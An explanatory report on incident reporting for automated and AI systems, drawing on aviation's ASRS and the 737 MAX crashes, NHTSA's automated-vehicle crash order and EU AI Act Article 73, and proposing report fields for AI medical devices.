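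WHO wants an independent committee to assess vaccine cases, and Mui and colleagues want the group in charge of AI reviews to be independent of AI development and vendor relationships. Independent reviewers can do little without the evidence, which outsiders lacked in the dispute over Medtronic's heart monitors. The hospital could keep its own copy of the input and output from the time of the event, and the manufacturer could run the replay in front of an outside reviewer. The reviewer could then confirm that the replay matched what the clinician had seen, and the manufacturer could keep its model secret.

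## Aviation reports, flight recorders and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation accident investigators can often check what an aircraft's automation did without relying on the manufacturer's account, because airliners carry flight recorders. Reports to ASRS are a different kind of evidence, because NASA does not investigate the causes of the events they describe.

### How ASRS works

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. ASRS grew out of that crash, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The FAA pays for the system but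 asked NASA to run it because pilots might not trust an agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and combine it with any other reports on the same event. They may phone the reporter to clarify details. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and destroy the original.

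The FAA encourages reporting by offering limited protection. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident, the FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate as long as they reported the event to NASA within 10 days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or events that reveal a lack of competence. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

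A nurse who reports an AI error usually gets no such benefit. The protection probably affects which events people report, because a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude needs it more than one who notices an odd display and breaks no rule. The FAA acknowledges that some people report to reduce their own blame, but says this is becoming less common.

ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could correct a hazard. Fewer than 20% of reports enter its database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, so outside researchers see only the reports that analysts selected from those submitted voluntarily.

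The coded records can include facts that device reports lack. One record in NASA's *Multi-Engine Turbojet Aircraft Upsets Incidents* (2024) lists a captain's experience as 165 hours in the previous 90 days and 10,000 hours on that type of aircraft. In another, an airliner approaching Indianapolis in July 2023 started to dive and then began climbing away from the runway, seemingly on its own. Analysts coded the autoflight system as malfunctioning but listed ground equipment or facilities as the primary problem. A similar record for triage software could show that the model gave a wrong answer because the scanner had sent it a bad image.

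But the codes are only as accurate as the reporter's account. In NASA's *B737 MAX 8 Autoflight Anomaly* (2025), a captain reported that a display showed the aircraft as too high on its planned descent, which did not match the crew's mental arithmetic. The record lists the component as "Navigation Database". That may be correct, but NASA did not investigate the report.

NASA also warns that the number of reports cannot show how common a problem is. It receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, and says these could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. A count provides only a minimum. In NASA's hypothetical example, 881 reports of aircraft straying off course would mean at least 881 such events had occurred.

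Even experienced observers make mistakes in their reports. The FAA notes that senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data.

### The component that pilots could not name

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control system that earlier 737s lacked, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because larger engines had changed how the aircraft behaved near a stall, according to AIN (2018). The Senate Commerce Committee published an explanation of MCAS from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US accident investigator. The system acted only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up, and one sensor's reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was above a threshold. It then pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of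 the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches, but MCAS would act again if the reading stayed high, so a faulty sensor could trigger repeated nose-down commands.

MCAS was conventional automation that followed fixed rules, not machine learning. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, still has an entry for the MCAS crashes, and that entry includes Forbes' *Crash Of Lion Air 737 MAX Raises Questions About Autopilot* (2018). Counting every entry as a failure of a trained model would wrongly include these crashes.

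On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, confirmed to Congress that pilots did not know before the crash that MCAS was on the aircraft (Lewis, 2019), so they could not have named it in a report.

The crew who flew the same aircraft the day before had also experienced a faulty MCAS activation. They worked through three checklists, including one for a runaway stabiliser (uncontrolled movement of the horizontal tail), and finished the flight adjusting the tail manually. According to the NTSB, the captain then told an engineer about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light for another system. These symptoms were real, but the engineer could not tell from them that automation had been pushing the nose down.

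The crew's ignorance of MCAS explains only part of that omission. They knew they had used the runaway stabiliser checklist but did not record this in the aircraft's logs. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that the next crew therefore took off without knowing what had happened. A reporter who cannot name a component can still describe what it did, and a fuller description here might have kept the aircraft on the ground.

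A separate warning might have helped the engineer. Boeing had built an alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. Boeing's engineers knew this for 13 months before the company told the FAA, according to AIN's *FAA Chief Faults Boeing for Lack of Clarity on MCAS* (2019). FAA officials played down the alert as more of a maintenance feature than a safety one, but a maintenance engineer needed that information after the earlier flight.

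### What US pilots reported

On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to revise their flight manuals to explain how to recognise and respond to MCAS problems, so some of the US pilots who reported trouble with the MAX in late 2018 had heard of MCAS. One first officer had discussed the new guidance with the captain before departure. Two or three seconds after the captain engaged the autopilot, the nose dropped and the aircraft began descending at 1,200 to 1,500 feet per minute. The captain disconnected the autopilot and resumed the climb.

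A captain who described a similar drop would normally have blamed a mistake in setting up the automation, but neither pilot could find one. The captain reported the brief, harmless event partly because of the concerns about the MAX. This looks like stimulated reporting, prompted by publicity about the crash.

After a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, journalists searched the ASRS database. The Dallas Morning News found at least five complaints about the aircraft and presented them as being about MCAS, the system suspected in the Lion Air crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). But an American Airlines pilot quoted in HeraldNet's *Pilots reported issues with new 737s but are they relevant* objected that MCAS works only with the autopilot off, and the NTSB's description of the system supports him. In both accounts above, the nose dropped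 with the autopilot on, so MCAS could not have started the descent.

The FAA reviewed recent ASRS reports that mentioned MCAS or difficulty controlling the MAX, and none of the reporters attributed their problem to MCAS (Elwell, 2019, *The State of Airline Safety*). That is weak evidence that MCAS was not involved, since pilots could feel the nose drop but might not know which system had moved it. The autopilot's status, which is equivalent to the AI state, is better evidence. Elwell's testimony does not identify any of the US reports as an MCAS event.

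Outsiders could not easily settle the remaining cases. NASA removes the airline's name and the exact time of the event, so nobody can match a report in the public database to the recorder data from that flight. This protects the reporter but prevents the most useful check for establishing cause.

The most useful complaint may have come from a pilot who called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient" and wondered what else Boeing had not explained. The pilot was not reporting a sudden descent, and did not need to identify a malfunction to see that crews lacked information about their aircraft. A radiologist could file a similar report about triage software whose vendor had changed the model without telling anyone.

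### How investigators established the cause

Immediately after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA found no basis in its data, including the ASRS reports, for grounding the MAX. On 13 March, wreckage showed how the crashed aircraft had been configured just after take-off, and better satellite data showed its path. Both resembled the Lion Air flight closely enough to suggest a shared cause, so the FAA grounded the MAX that day, before it had the contents of the flight recorders.

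Within a month of the Lion Air crash, investigators had data from the aircraft's flight recorder. The data showed an automatic system repeatedly pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to control the aircraft, according to DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018). But one investigator said at the time that it was too early to know whether the system had contributed to the crash. The investigators knew the order of events but not why the system had activated or why the crew had not recovered.

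The committee found that the angle sensor was wrong by 21 degrees and that nobody had detected this before take-off. It could not determine whether engineers had tested the repaired sensor properly when they installed it. The recorder could show that the system had a bad input, but investigators needed maintenance records to learn how the bad sensor had got onto the aircraft, and those records were incomplete.

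A log of the scan, the model's score and the radiologist's actions would provide a similar sequence for triage software. Unlike a replay, it would show what the radiologist did next. As with the sensor, investigators might need other records to find out why a scan was faulty.

The Indonesian committee's final report, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, the report defined these as actions, omissions, events or conditions without which the accident would have been less likely or less severe. MCAS's reliance on one sensor and the missing log entries both met the definition. Unlike an assessor using the Naranjo score, the committee did not have to choose a single cause. An AI investigation needs a similar definition of attribution.

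### Pilots, automation or both

The Ethiopian investigation shows that investigators can disagree even when they have good recordings. Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022 and emphasised a faulty sensor and the design of MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, agreed that the design mattered but said the report neglected the pilots' performance. They said the Ethiopians had ignored or suppressed information from both flight recorders, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Some people involved in the investigation thought the crew's performance had played a greater role than the design.

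The two sides also disagreed about why the sensor had failed. The Ethiopian report attributed the failure to electrical problems that dated from the aircraft's production, while NTSB (2023) thought that an object, probably a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. Only the first explanation points to Boeing's factory. Both sides had national interests at stake, since Ethiopia was examining one of its own airlines and the United States had a US-built aircraft to defend.

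The pilots on the flight before the Lion Air crash survived the same kind of failure, which is the best evidence that a crew's actions could affect the outcome. A better-prepared crew might have saved the aircraft the next day. But the earlier pilots had to improvise a response to MCAS, a system nobody had told them about, and the crew of the fatal flight also had to deal with multiple alerts and radio calls. Boeing could have removed the danger for every crew by designing MCAS to compare two sensors.

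Both arguments are sound because they use different comparisons. One is about what would have happened with the same automation and a different crew, and the other is about the same crew with better automation. The same is true when a radiologist relies on triage software that missed a bleed. If either a more alert radiologist or better software would have prevented the harm, dividing the blame into percentages that add up to 100 would misdescribe the event.

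Regulators can act without deciding how much each factor contributed to an accident. FAA (2022) lists safety issues including MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands, the crew's recognition and response, and maintenance procedures. A hospital could similarly correct a model, change its display and retrain staff after one missed bleed.

Automation being on during an incident also doesn't show that it caused the incident. Pilots use automated systems for as much as 90% of flight time, according to a government watchdog's testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-353*. At that rate, if 100 incidents had nothing to do with automation and occurred evenly throughout flights, about 90 would happen while it was on. Similarly, if a hospital runs every head scan through triage software, the software will have been on for every bleed that was read late, whether or not it caused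 the delay.

### What medicine could copy

ASRS works alongside other sources of safety data, which make up for some of its weaknesses.

| Source | What it adds to voluntary reports | Main obstacle for AI in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory notification of accidents and serious incidents | Less dependence on people's willingness to report | Nobody may recognise an AI error |
| Routine analysis of flight data | Problems that crews did not notice or report | Hospitals use many different systems |
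| Independent investigation | A judgement about cause from people outside the company | Too many harms to investigate them all |
| Counts of flights | A denominator | Regulators rarely receive counts of use |

The protections for reporters would be among the easiest features of ASRS to copy. A body without power to punish hospitals or clinicians could receive reports on AI, phone the people who sent them and issue warnings. Unlike ASRS, it would need to keep some link between a report and the hospital's logs until someone had saved the relevant data. Otherwise, investigators could never check what the model had done. The body could obtain a copy of the log, remove the names of staff and patients, and then break the link.

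Collecting denominators should also be feasible. US airlines had one passenger death in over 90 million flights in the decade before March 2019, a rate that nobody could have calculated from ASRS reports. Triage software already processes every scan, so it could count them automatically. The count would be harder to interpret than in aviation, because two hospitals with the same product may use different alert thresholds.

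Routine flight-data analysis depends more on the operator. The NTSB wants operators to download recorder data regularly, look for departures from normal procedures, and use the results to improve safety, not to punish. In 2019 it was still urging the FAA to require recorders and monitoring programmes at charter and air-taxi companies. Hospitals vary widely in equipment and technical staff, so they may resemble these smaller operators more than large airlines. Large hospital groups could probably begin this kind of analysis first.

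Even airliners do not record everything. The NTSB had asked the FAA to require cockpit image recorders, and in 2019 it classified the FAA's response as unacceptable. Without images, investigators may know what a system displayed but not what the pilots could see or were doing. A hospital log has the same limitation if it records that software sent an alert but not whether the radiologist opened it.

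Independent investigation would address the conflict of interest in having a manufacturer investigate its own device. Under international air accident rules, the country where a crash happens leads the investigation. The countries that designed and built the aircraft may take part, and Boeing's specialists advised the NTSB on both MAX crashes. A medical investigator could use a manufacturer's expertise in the same way without letting the manufacturer decide the cause.

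There are too many device reports to investigate them all this way. NTSB adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, while FDA receives over two million device reports a year. But Reuters found only about 1,400 reports on AI devices from 2021 to October 2025, or roughly 290 a year. An agency much smaller than NTSB could examine all of those if it had access to the logs, starting with injuries and disputed malfunctions, although better reporting would increase the number.

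Even strong evidence does not ensure that a regulator will act. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (Polek, 2019) reported that, after the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the MAX. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software change, and the Ethiopian crash happened before the change was ready.

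## Crash and incident reporting rules written for automated systems

After an air crash, investigators can learn from the flight recorder whether the autopilot was on. For road crashes, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asks for the equivalent information in the first report. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while a vehicle's automation is in use. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), show how much a regulator gains by asking whether the AI was in use, a question that FDA's device form leaves out.

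### Who must report, and when

The order covers two kinds of system. A *Level 2* driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must pay full attention throughout. An *automated driving system* does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, use an automated driving system.

NHTSA has named 106 companies that must report, including carmakers, suppliers of automation and operators of driverless vehicles. Drivers and owners have no duty to report. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

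| Most serious result of the crash | Level 2 | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A truck tows a vehicle away | No report | Within 5 days |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |

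The reporting deadline runs from the day the company learns of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. The company must report the crash even if nobody suspects that the automation was at fault. A device manufacturer, by contrast, does not have to report an injury to FDA if it decides that its product probably played no part.

A system counts as engaged if it was on at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts. If the window were much shorter, a system that returned control to the driver two seconds before impact would not count as engaged, even though the driver might have had no time to react. But the 30-second window also includes crashes in which the driver had been in full control for 25 seconds and made a mistake.

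The report form also has fields for the version of the automation and whether the vehicle was within its *operational design domain*, the conditions the system was designed for. However, a company can enter just a trade name as the version, and it could update the model several times without changing that name.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep a report's version, operational design domain answer, and narrative confidential. Outsiders would most need these parts to judge the cause. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe the crashes, in which Tesla's automation was reportedly engaged, and question how much the public can learn from redacted records. NHTSA can read the full reports and demand more data, so redaction limits outside scrutiny more than the regulator's.

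### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update. NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days because its staff often did not follow up for several days, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The agency also stopped requiring two companies to report the same crash unless they had different information.

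The same amendment dropped the reporting requirement for Level 2 crashes whose most serious result was a tow-away. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, objected that NHTSA should have been strengthening the programme instead of cutting it back. A driver-assistance system could now steer a car into a ditch and wreck it, and nobody would have to report the crash if no air bag inflated and nobody went to hospital. Comparisons of totals from before and after June 2025 also have to exclude tow-away-only crashes from the earlier Level 2 figures, or these systems will seem to have suddenly become safer.

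NHTSA needed new approval from the White House budget office to keep collecting the reports. It asked for comments in March 2026 and received 14. In May it announced that it would keep the order unchanged, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It also plans to write the order into permanent regulations. Unless it does so by then, the current duty to report ends in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the amendment.

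Some commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage. It refused, saying that the order is meant to give early warning, not to compare products, and that it can demand mileage during an investigation. That is reasonable if one strange crash is enough to reveal a defect. It is less convincing for a software update that makes ordinary crashes 30% more common, because no single report would look unusual and NHTSA might never open the investigation in which it would ask for the mileage.

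### Why the counts cannot rank systems

By 15 May 2022, companies had reported 392 crashes of vehicles with Level 2 systems, according to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022). Six were fatal and five caused serious injuries. Those 11 crashes are 11% of the 98 whose severity the companies reported, but only 3% of the total. The true share could lie outside that range, because a company that had only data from the car might not know whether anyone was hurt.

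A second NHTSA *Summary Report* (2022) counted 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Of these, 108 involved no reported injuries and one involved a serious injury. Operators of these vehicles had to report even minor damage, while crashes of cars with Level 2 systems had to be serious to be counted, so the figures do not show that driverless cars had milder crashes.

NHTSA now expects about 3,704 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems, which it says matches what it has been receiving, and about 5,425 on automated driving systems. The 2022 counts, annualized, were roughly 470 and 156. Level 2 reports have therefore risen about eightfold and reports on automated driving systems about 35-fold, even though the rules have become narrower. Far more of these vehicles are on the road, but nobody can tell how much of the increase that explains without knowing their mileage.

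Tesla accounted for 273 of the first 392 reported Level 2 crashes, or 70%, according to The Drive. Honda and its Acura brand had 90 and Subaru had 10. Tesla's higher count might reflect more crashes, more cars in use or better information. If a car sends data to its maker, the maker can learn within minutes that an air bag inflated while the automation was on. Otherwise, the maker may learn of the crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention the automation. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker with better data may report more crashes for that reason alone.

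In the terms used for device reports, the connection raises the probability of recognition. The effect can be large enough to reverse a comparison between two makers, as these invented figures show:

| | Maker A, connected cars | Maker B, unconnected cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Crashes that meet the threshold | 400 | 100 |
| True rate per million miles | 0.4 | 1.0 |
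| Share the maker learns about | 90% | 20% |
| Reports | 360 | 20 |
| Reports per million miles | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Maker B's system crashes two and a half times as often as maker A's, but maker A files 18 times as many reports. Dividing by miles driven narrows the gap, but maker A still looks almost twice as dangerous. A fair comparison needs both the miles driven and an estimate of the share of crashes each maker knows about.

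Investigators also can't use the order's data for the simplest test of an AI function, comparing crashes with the function on and off. Companies report a crash only if the system was engaged, so the data omit crashes of the same cars under human control. Investigators would face the same problem if an insulin pump maker reported low blood sugar only when the AI was on.

### Why "engaged" does not mean "caused"

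At 3:46 one morning in September 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane when a car hit it from behind. A passenger reported a moderate injury. Waymo correctly noted, in an account reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, that the automated driving system was engaged, but a careful human driver would also have been stopped there.

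A crash in Atlanta the next month is harder to judge. According to The Machine Record, the robotaxi was turning into a one-way street when it met a pickup truck coming the wrong way. It stopped to let the truck pass, but as the truck turned, its trailer scraped the robotaxi's side. A passenger went to hospital with minor injuries. The truck driver's mistake clearly contributed. A human driving the robotaxi might have seen the truck sooner and waited before turning, or might have stopped in the same spot. An investigator could replay the sensor data to see when the system detected the truck, but would still have to estimate what a human would have done.

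The damage in the 2022 reports suggests that crashes like the first one were common. Automated vehicles were most often damaged at the rear, while cars with Level 2 systems were most often damaged at the front. But an automated vehicle hit from behind may still have contributed to the crash, for example by braking sharply for no reason. NHTSA acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, although its 2025 amendment ended the reporting requirement for many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary one.

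"Engaged" also describes the whole driving system, not the AI component, so a crash is reportable if a tyre bursts or a brake fails while the system is on. Analysts can use the field to exclude crashes in which the automation had been off for more than 30 seconds. Most device reports don't allow a comparable exclusion, but identifying the cause of a crash still requires other evidence.

A rule triggered by crashes can also miss failures that are plainly the automation's fault. Waymo's robotaxis drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions, so the order did not require it to report these incidents. Waymo recalled the software and said it had finished installing a correction by 17 November 2025. NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents had happened after that date,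 and in November 2026 it opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles.

The timing does not prove that the correction made things worse, because Waymo's cars may have encountered many more school buses in the later period, and people may have been watching for the problem. But a correction that worked should have left few incidents to report. Investigators could ask whether the correction had worked only because they knew when the software had changed.

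### Adding miles and human drivers

Driverless cars are one of the few AI products for which researchers have good counts of both serious events and use. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took Waymo's crash data from its reports to NHTSA. For the human benchmark, they combined police crash records with estimates of how far people drive in the same areas.

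A study found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections. It counted all crashes regardless of fault, so its results did not depend on anyone's judgement about cause.

The main objection to the study is that Waymo's own researchers carried it out and chose the benchmark. The benchmark matters because Waymo has to report even slight contact, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes. The researchers reduced this problem by focusing on injuries and air bag deployments, and they raised the human injury rate to account for crashes missing from police records. If they raised it too much, human drivers look worse than they are, though the gap is too wide for the adjustment alone to explain. Serious crashes are also rare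 enough that a few more would have noticeably changed the 85% figure.

Waymo has since claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The improvement could come from better software or from driving in different places. Location seems to matter. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) describes a study in which Phoenix had the widest gap between robotaxis and human drivers. A company might therefore improve its average by moving half its fleet to Phoenix, without changing its software, unless the human benchmark were adjusted to match.

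These studies compare using the AI with not using it, so they do not establish that the AI works correctly. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers and still pass stopped school buses, in which case NHTSA would be right to demand a correction.

Level 2 systems are harder to assess because a driver and a machine share the work and the manufacturer usually controls the mileage data. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, combines NHTSA's crash reports with Tesla's own figures for Full Self-Driving (FSD), its most advanced Level 2 software. From January to September 2026, Tesla reported 414 crashes with inflated air bags away from highways, up 186% in a year, and 536 on highways, up 160%. The newsletter argues that crashes grew faster than miles. It also notes that the share of FSD miles away from highways rose from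 36% to 42%, and that city driving is more complex.

The shift to city driving probably explains very little. If city driving accounted for 42% of the miles and 414 of the 950 crashes, or 44%, then it was only slightly more dangerous per mile than highway driving, and moving six miles in every hundred from highways to cities would raise the overall crash rate by less than 1%. But this calculation may be unreliable, because the crash counts appear to cover all of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, including the older Autopilot, while the miles are for FSD alone. If people use Autopilot mainly on highways, the calculation overstates FSD's crash rate on highways and understates the effect of the shift to city driving.

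### The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, makes a possible causal link part of the duty to report. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include hiring and credit-scoring software and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. These providers must report any *serious incident* to national authorities. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. According to DLA Piper (2025), these are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

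The word "indirectly" matters because many AI systems advise people instead of acting themselves. If a bank's software wrongly scores an applicant as a bad risk and an employee then refuses the loan, the employee's decision does not exclude the case from the definition. The European Commission's draft guidance also defines "malfunction" broadly. Hunton, a law firm, lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples. That reading would make it harder for a provider to argue that an error was normal because the system performed as labelled.

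The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

This threshold requires less than proof, but the provider, which has an interest in finding no link, makes the first judgement. NHTSA receives many reports like the one about the red light, which reveal nothing about the automation. A European authority would receive fewer such reports, but it might never hear about a case like the wrong-way truck if the provider sincerely blamed the other driver.

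Under Article 73, the provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would be very useful to investigators because it helps preserve the model version for a replay, but the rule does not require the provider to have stored the original input.

For medical devices the duty is much narrower. Providers report under Article 73 only if the incident breaches fundamental rights obligations, and physical injuries go through the EU's existing rules for medical devices. If triage software missed a bleed, Article 73 would not require a report of the patient's injury. Article 73 might apply if the software consistently gave lower priority to patients of one ethnic group.

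The start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* is 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so in practice the reporting duty will probably begin on the later dates.

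The Commission published its draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted one. Unless it has, the broad reading of "malfunction" is only a proposal.

### A common format for AI incidents

The European Commission wants its approach to fit with international work, including a common reporting framework published in 2025 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The framework sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, covering the harm, the people and sector affected, and the system's data, model and task. Governments can adopt it, but it does not oblige any company to report.

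The OECD defines an AI incident in nearly the same words as the EU, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to harm. Because the definition includes "use", harm can count even if the system worked as designed, as the home heart monitor may have done when people misread its "normal" result. The OECD has a separate category, the *AI hazard*, for events that could plausibly lead to harm. Robotaxis passing stopped school buses would fit this category, although they fall outside NHTSA's order.

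Details about the data and the model could help analysts group similar failures across industries. But a person harmed by an AI system will seldom know these details, so their report will usually lack them even if it follows a common format.

| | NHTSA's order | Article 73 | OECD definition of an AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A crash above a set severity, with the system engaged | A serious incident with a high-risk system | Actual harm; reporting is voluntary |
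| AI state | Required | Not specified in the article | Not part of the definition |
| Version | Required, but may be only a trade name, and the public may not see it | Not specified in the article | Not part of the definition |
| User action | Mainly in the narrative | Indirect harm through a user counts | Harm from use counts, as well as malfunction |
| Denominator | None | None | None |
| Causal threshold | None | An established link or a reasonable likelihood of one | AI "directly or indirectly leads" to harm |

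## A report format that could reveal AI-specific failures

FDA could make device manufacturers record the AI's state, as NHTSA does for vehicles. But analysts still could not tell from that record whether the input was poor, another part of the product failed, the user misread a correct output, or the injury would have happened anyway. Testing those explanations would require more facts, which someone would have to save before the manufacturer replaces the model.

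### Ten fields and the explanations they test

Ten fields, added to those FDA's form already has for the product and the injury, would cover the main failures of attribution.

| Field | What it records | Allowed values | Who fills it in | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI function involved | The AI function that may have affected the event | Yes (with its name), no, unknown | Clinician; the hospital adds the name | The fault lay in hardware or ordinary software |
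| AI state | Whether the function was running | On, on earlier, off, failed, unknown | Device log | The AI was off and played no part |
| Model version and last update | The exact model, its settings and the date of the last change | Version code, settings, date | Device log | An update introduced the fault |
| Input reference and quality | A link to the stored input and the results of automatic checks | Link; passed, failed, not checked | Device log | A bad scan or wrong data caused the error |
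| Output and stated confidence | What the model produced and how certain it was | The output; a score or "none given" | Device log | The model was right and something went wrong later |
| What the user saw and did | What was on the screen and how the user responded | Shown or not shown; accepted, changed, overrode, ignored | Device log and clinician | The user never saw the output, or rejected it |
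| Operator's experience | Number of such procedures, and number with this device | Under 10, 10–49, 50–199, 200 or more, for each | Clinician | The operator lacked skill or practice |
| Site and patient group | The hospital, its equipment and relevant facts about the patient | Site code, equipment model, age band, sex, listed conditions | Hospital records | The fault affects one hospital or one kind of patient |
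| How the error was found | What first revealed it | Noticed at the time, complication, later review, publicity | Clinician | Reports rose because people looked harder |
| Replay | Whether anyone reran the case, and the result | Same output, different output, not done (with a reason) | Investigator | The error came from outside the model |

The AI state needs a time window that suits the product. NHTSA's 30-second window is reasonable for a car, but a surgeon may follow an AI-drawn plan for an hour after closing the planning screen. The option "on earlier" covers that case, which a choice between only "on" and "off" would record as "off".

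Existing forms for AI reports often have no field for the model's version. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name or leave the details to free text. Developers told the researchers that fixing a fault also requires knowing the version and how the user reached the model, because the same model may run on a website and inside other companies' products. According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), neither the AI Incident Database nor AIAAIC, another public collection, has a field for the version.

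If a model's answers vary between runs, its version number is not enough to replay an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends also recording settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the random seed, the number used to start the random sampling. It also recommends that developers log what changed in each version, so that investigators can check whether a recent update introduced the problem.

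Software can check much of the input automatically. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes checks on whether a scan is of the right type and body part, whether its resolution is within limits, and whether noise or movement has spoiled it. It suggests running these checks on one platform for all of a hospital's AI products, because building them separately for each product would cost too much. It also notes that few products estimate their own uncertainty, so the confidence field in a report would often read "none given". Where a score exists, it helps to distinguish a model that was wrong with high confidence from one whose low confidence was not shown on screen.

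The user's action shows whether a wrong output reached the patient's care. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 visits. Only 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Clinicians had apparently dropped or changed the other 48, but a record of outputs alone would not show this. Even the 67 did not necessarily hurt anyone. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events that the researchers judged related to the AI.

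### Two minutes for the clinician

A clinician would answer only six questions:

- Did harm occur, or did someone catch the error first?
- Was AI involved (yes, no or unknown)?
- What did you do with its output?
- How many of these procedures have you performed?
- How many of them were with this device?
- How did you find the error?

Six answers at ten seconds each take one minute, which leaves a second minute to describe what happened in a sentence or two. The device would log the AI state, version, input, output and screen display. Hospital records would supply the site and patient group, and an investigator would add the replay later. Mui and colleagues divide the work between clinicians and investigators in a similar way.

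Submitting the form should also lock the stored input and the log. Otherwise, the system may have deleted both by the time an investigator asks for them a month later.

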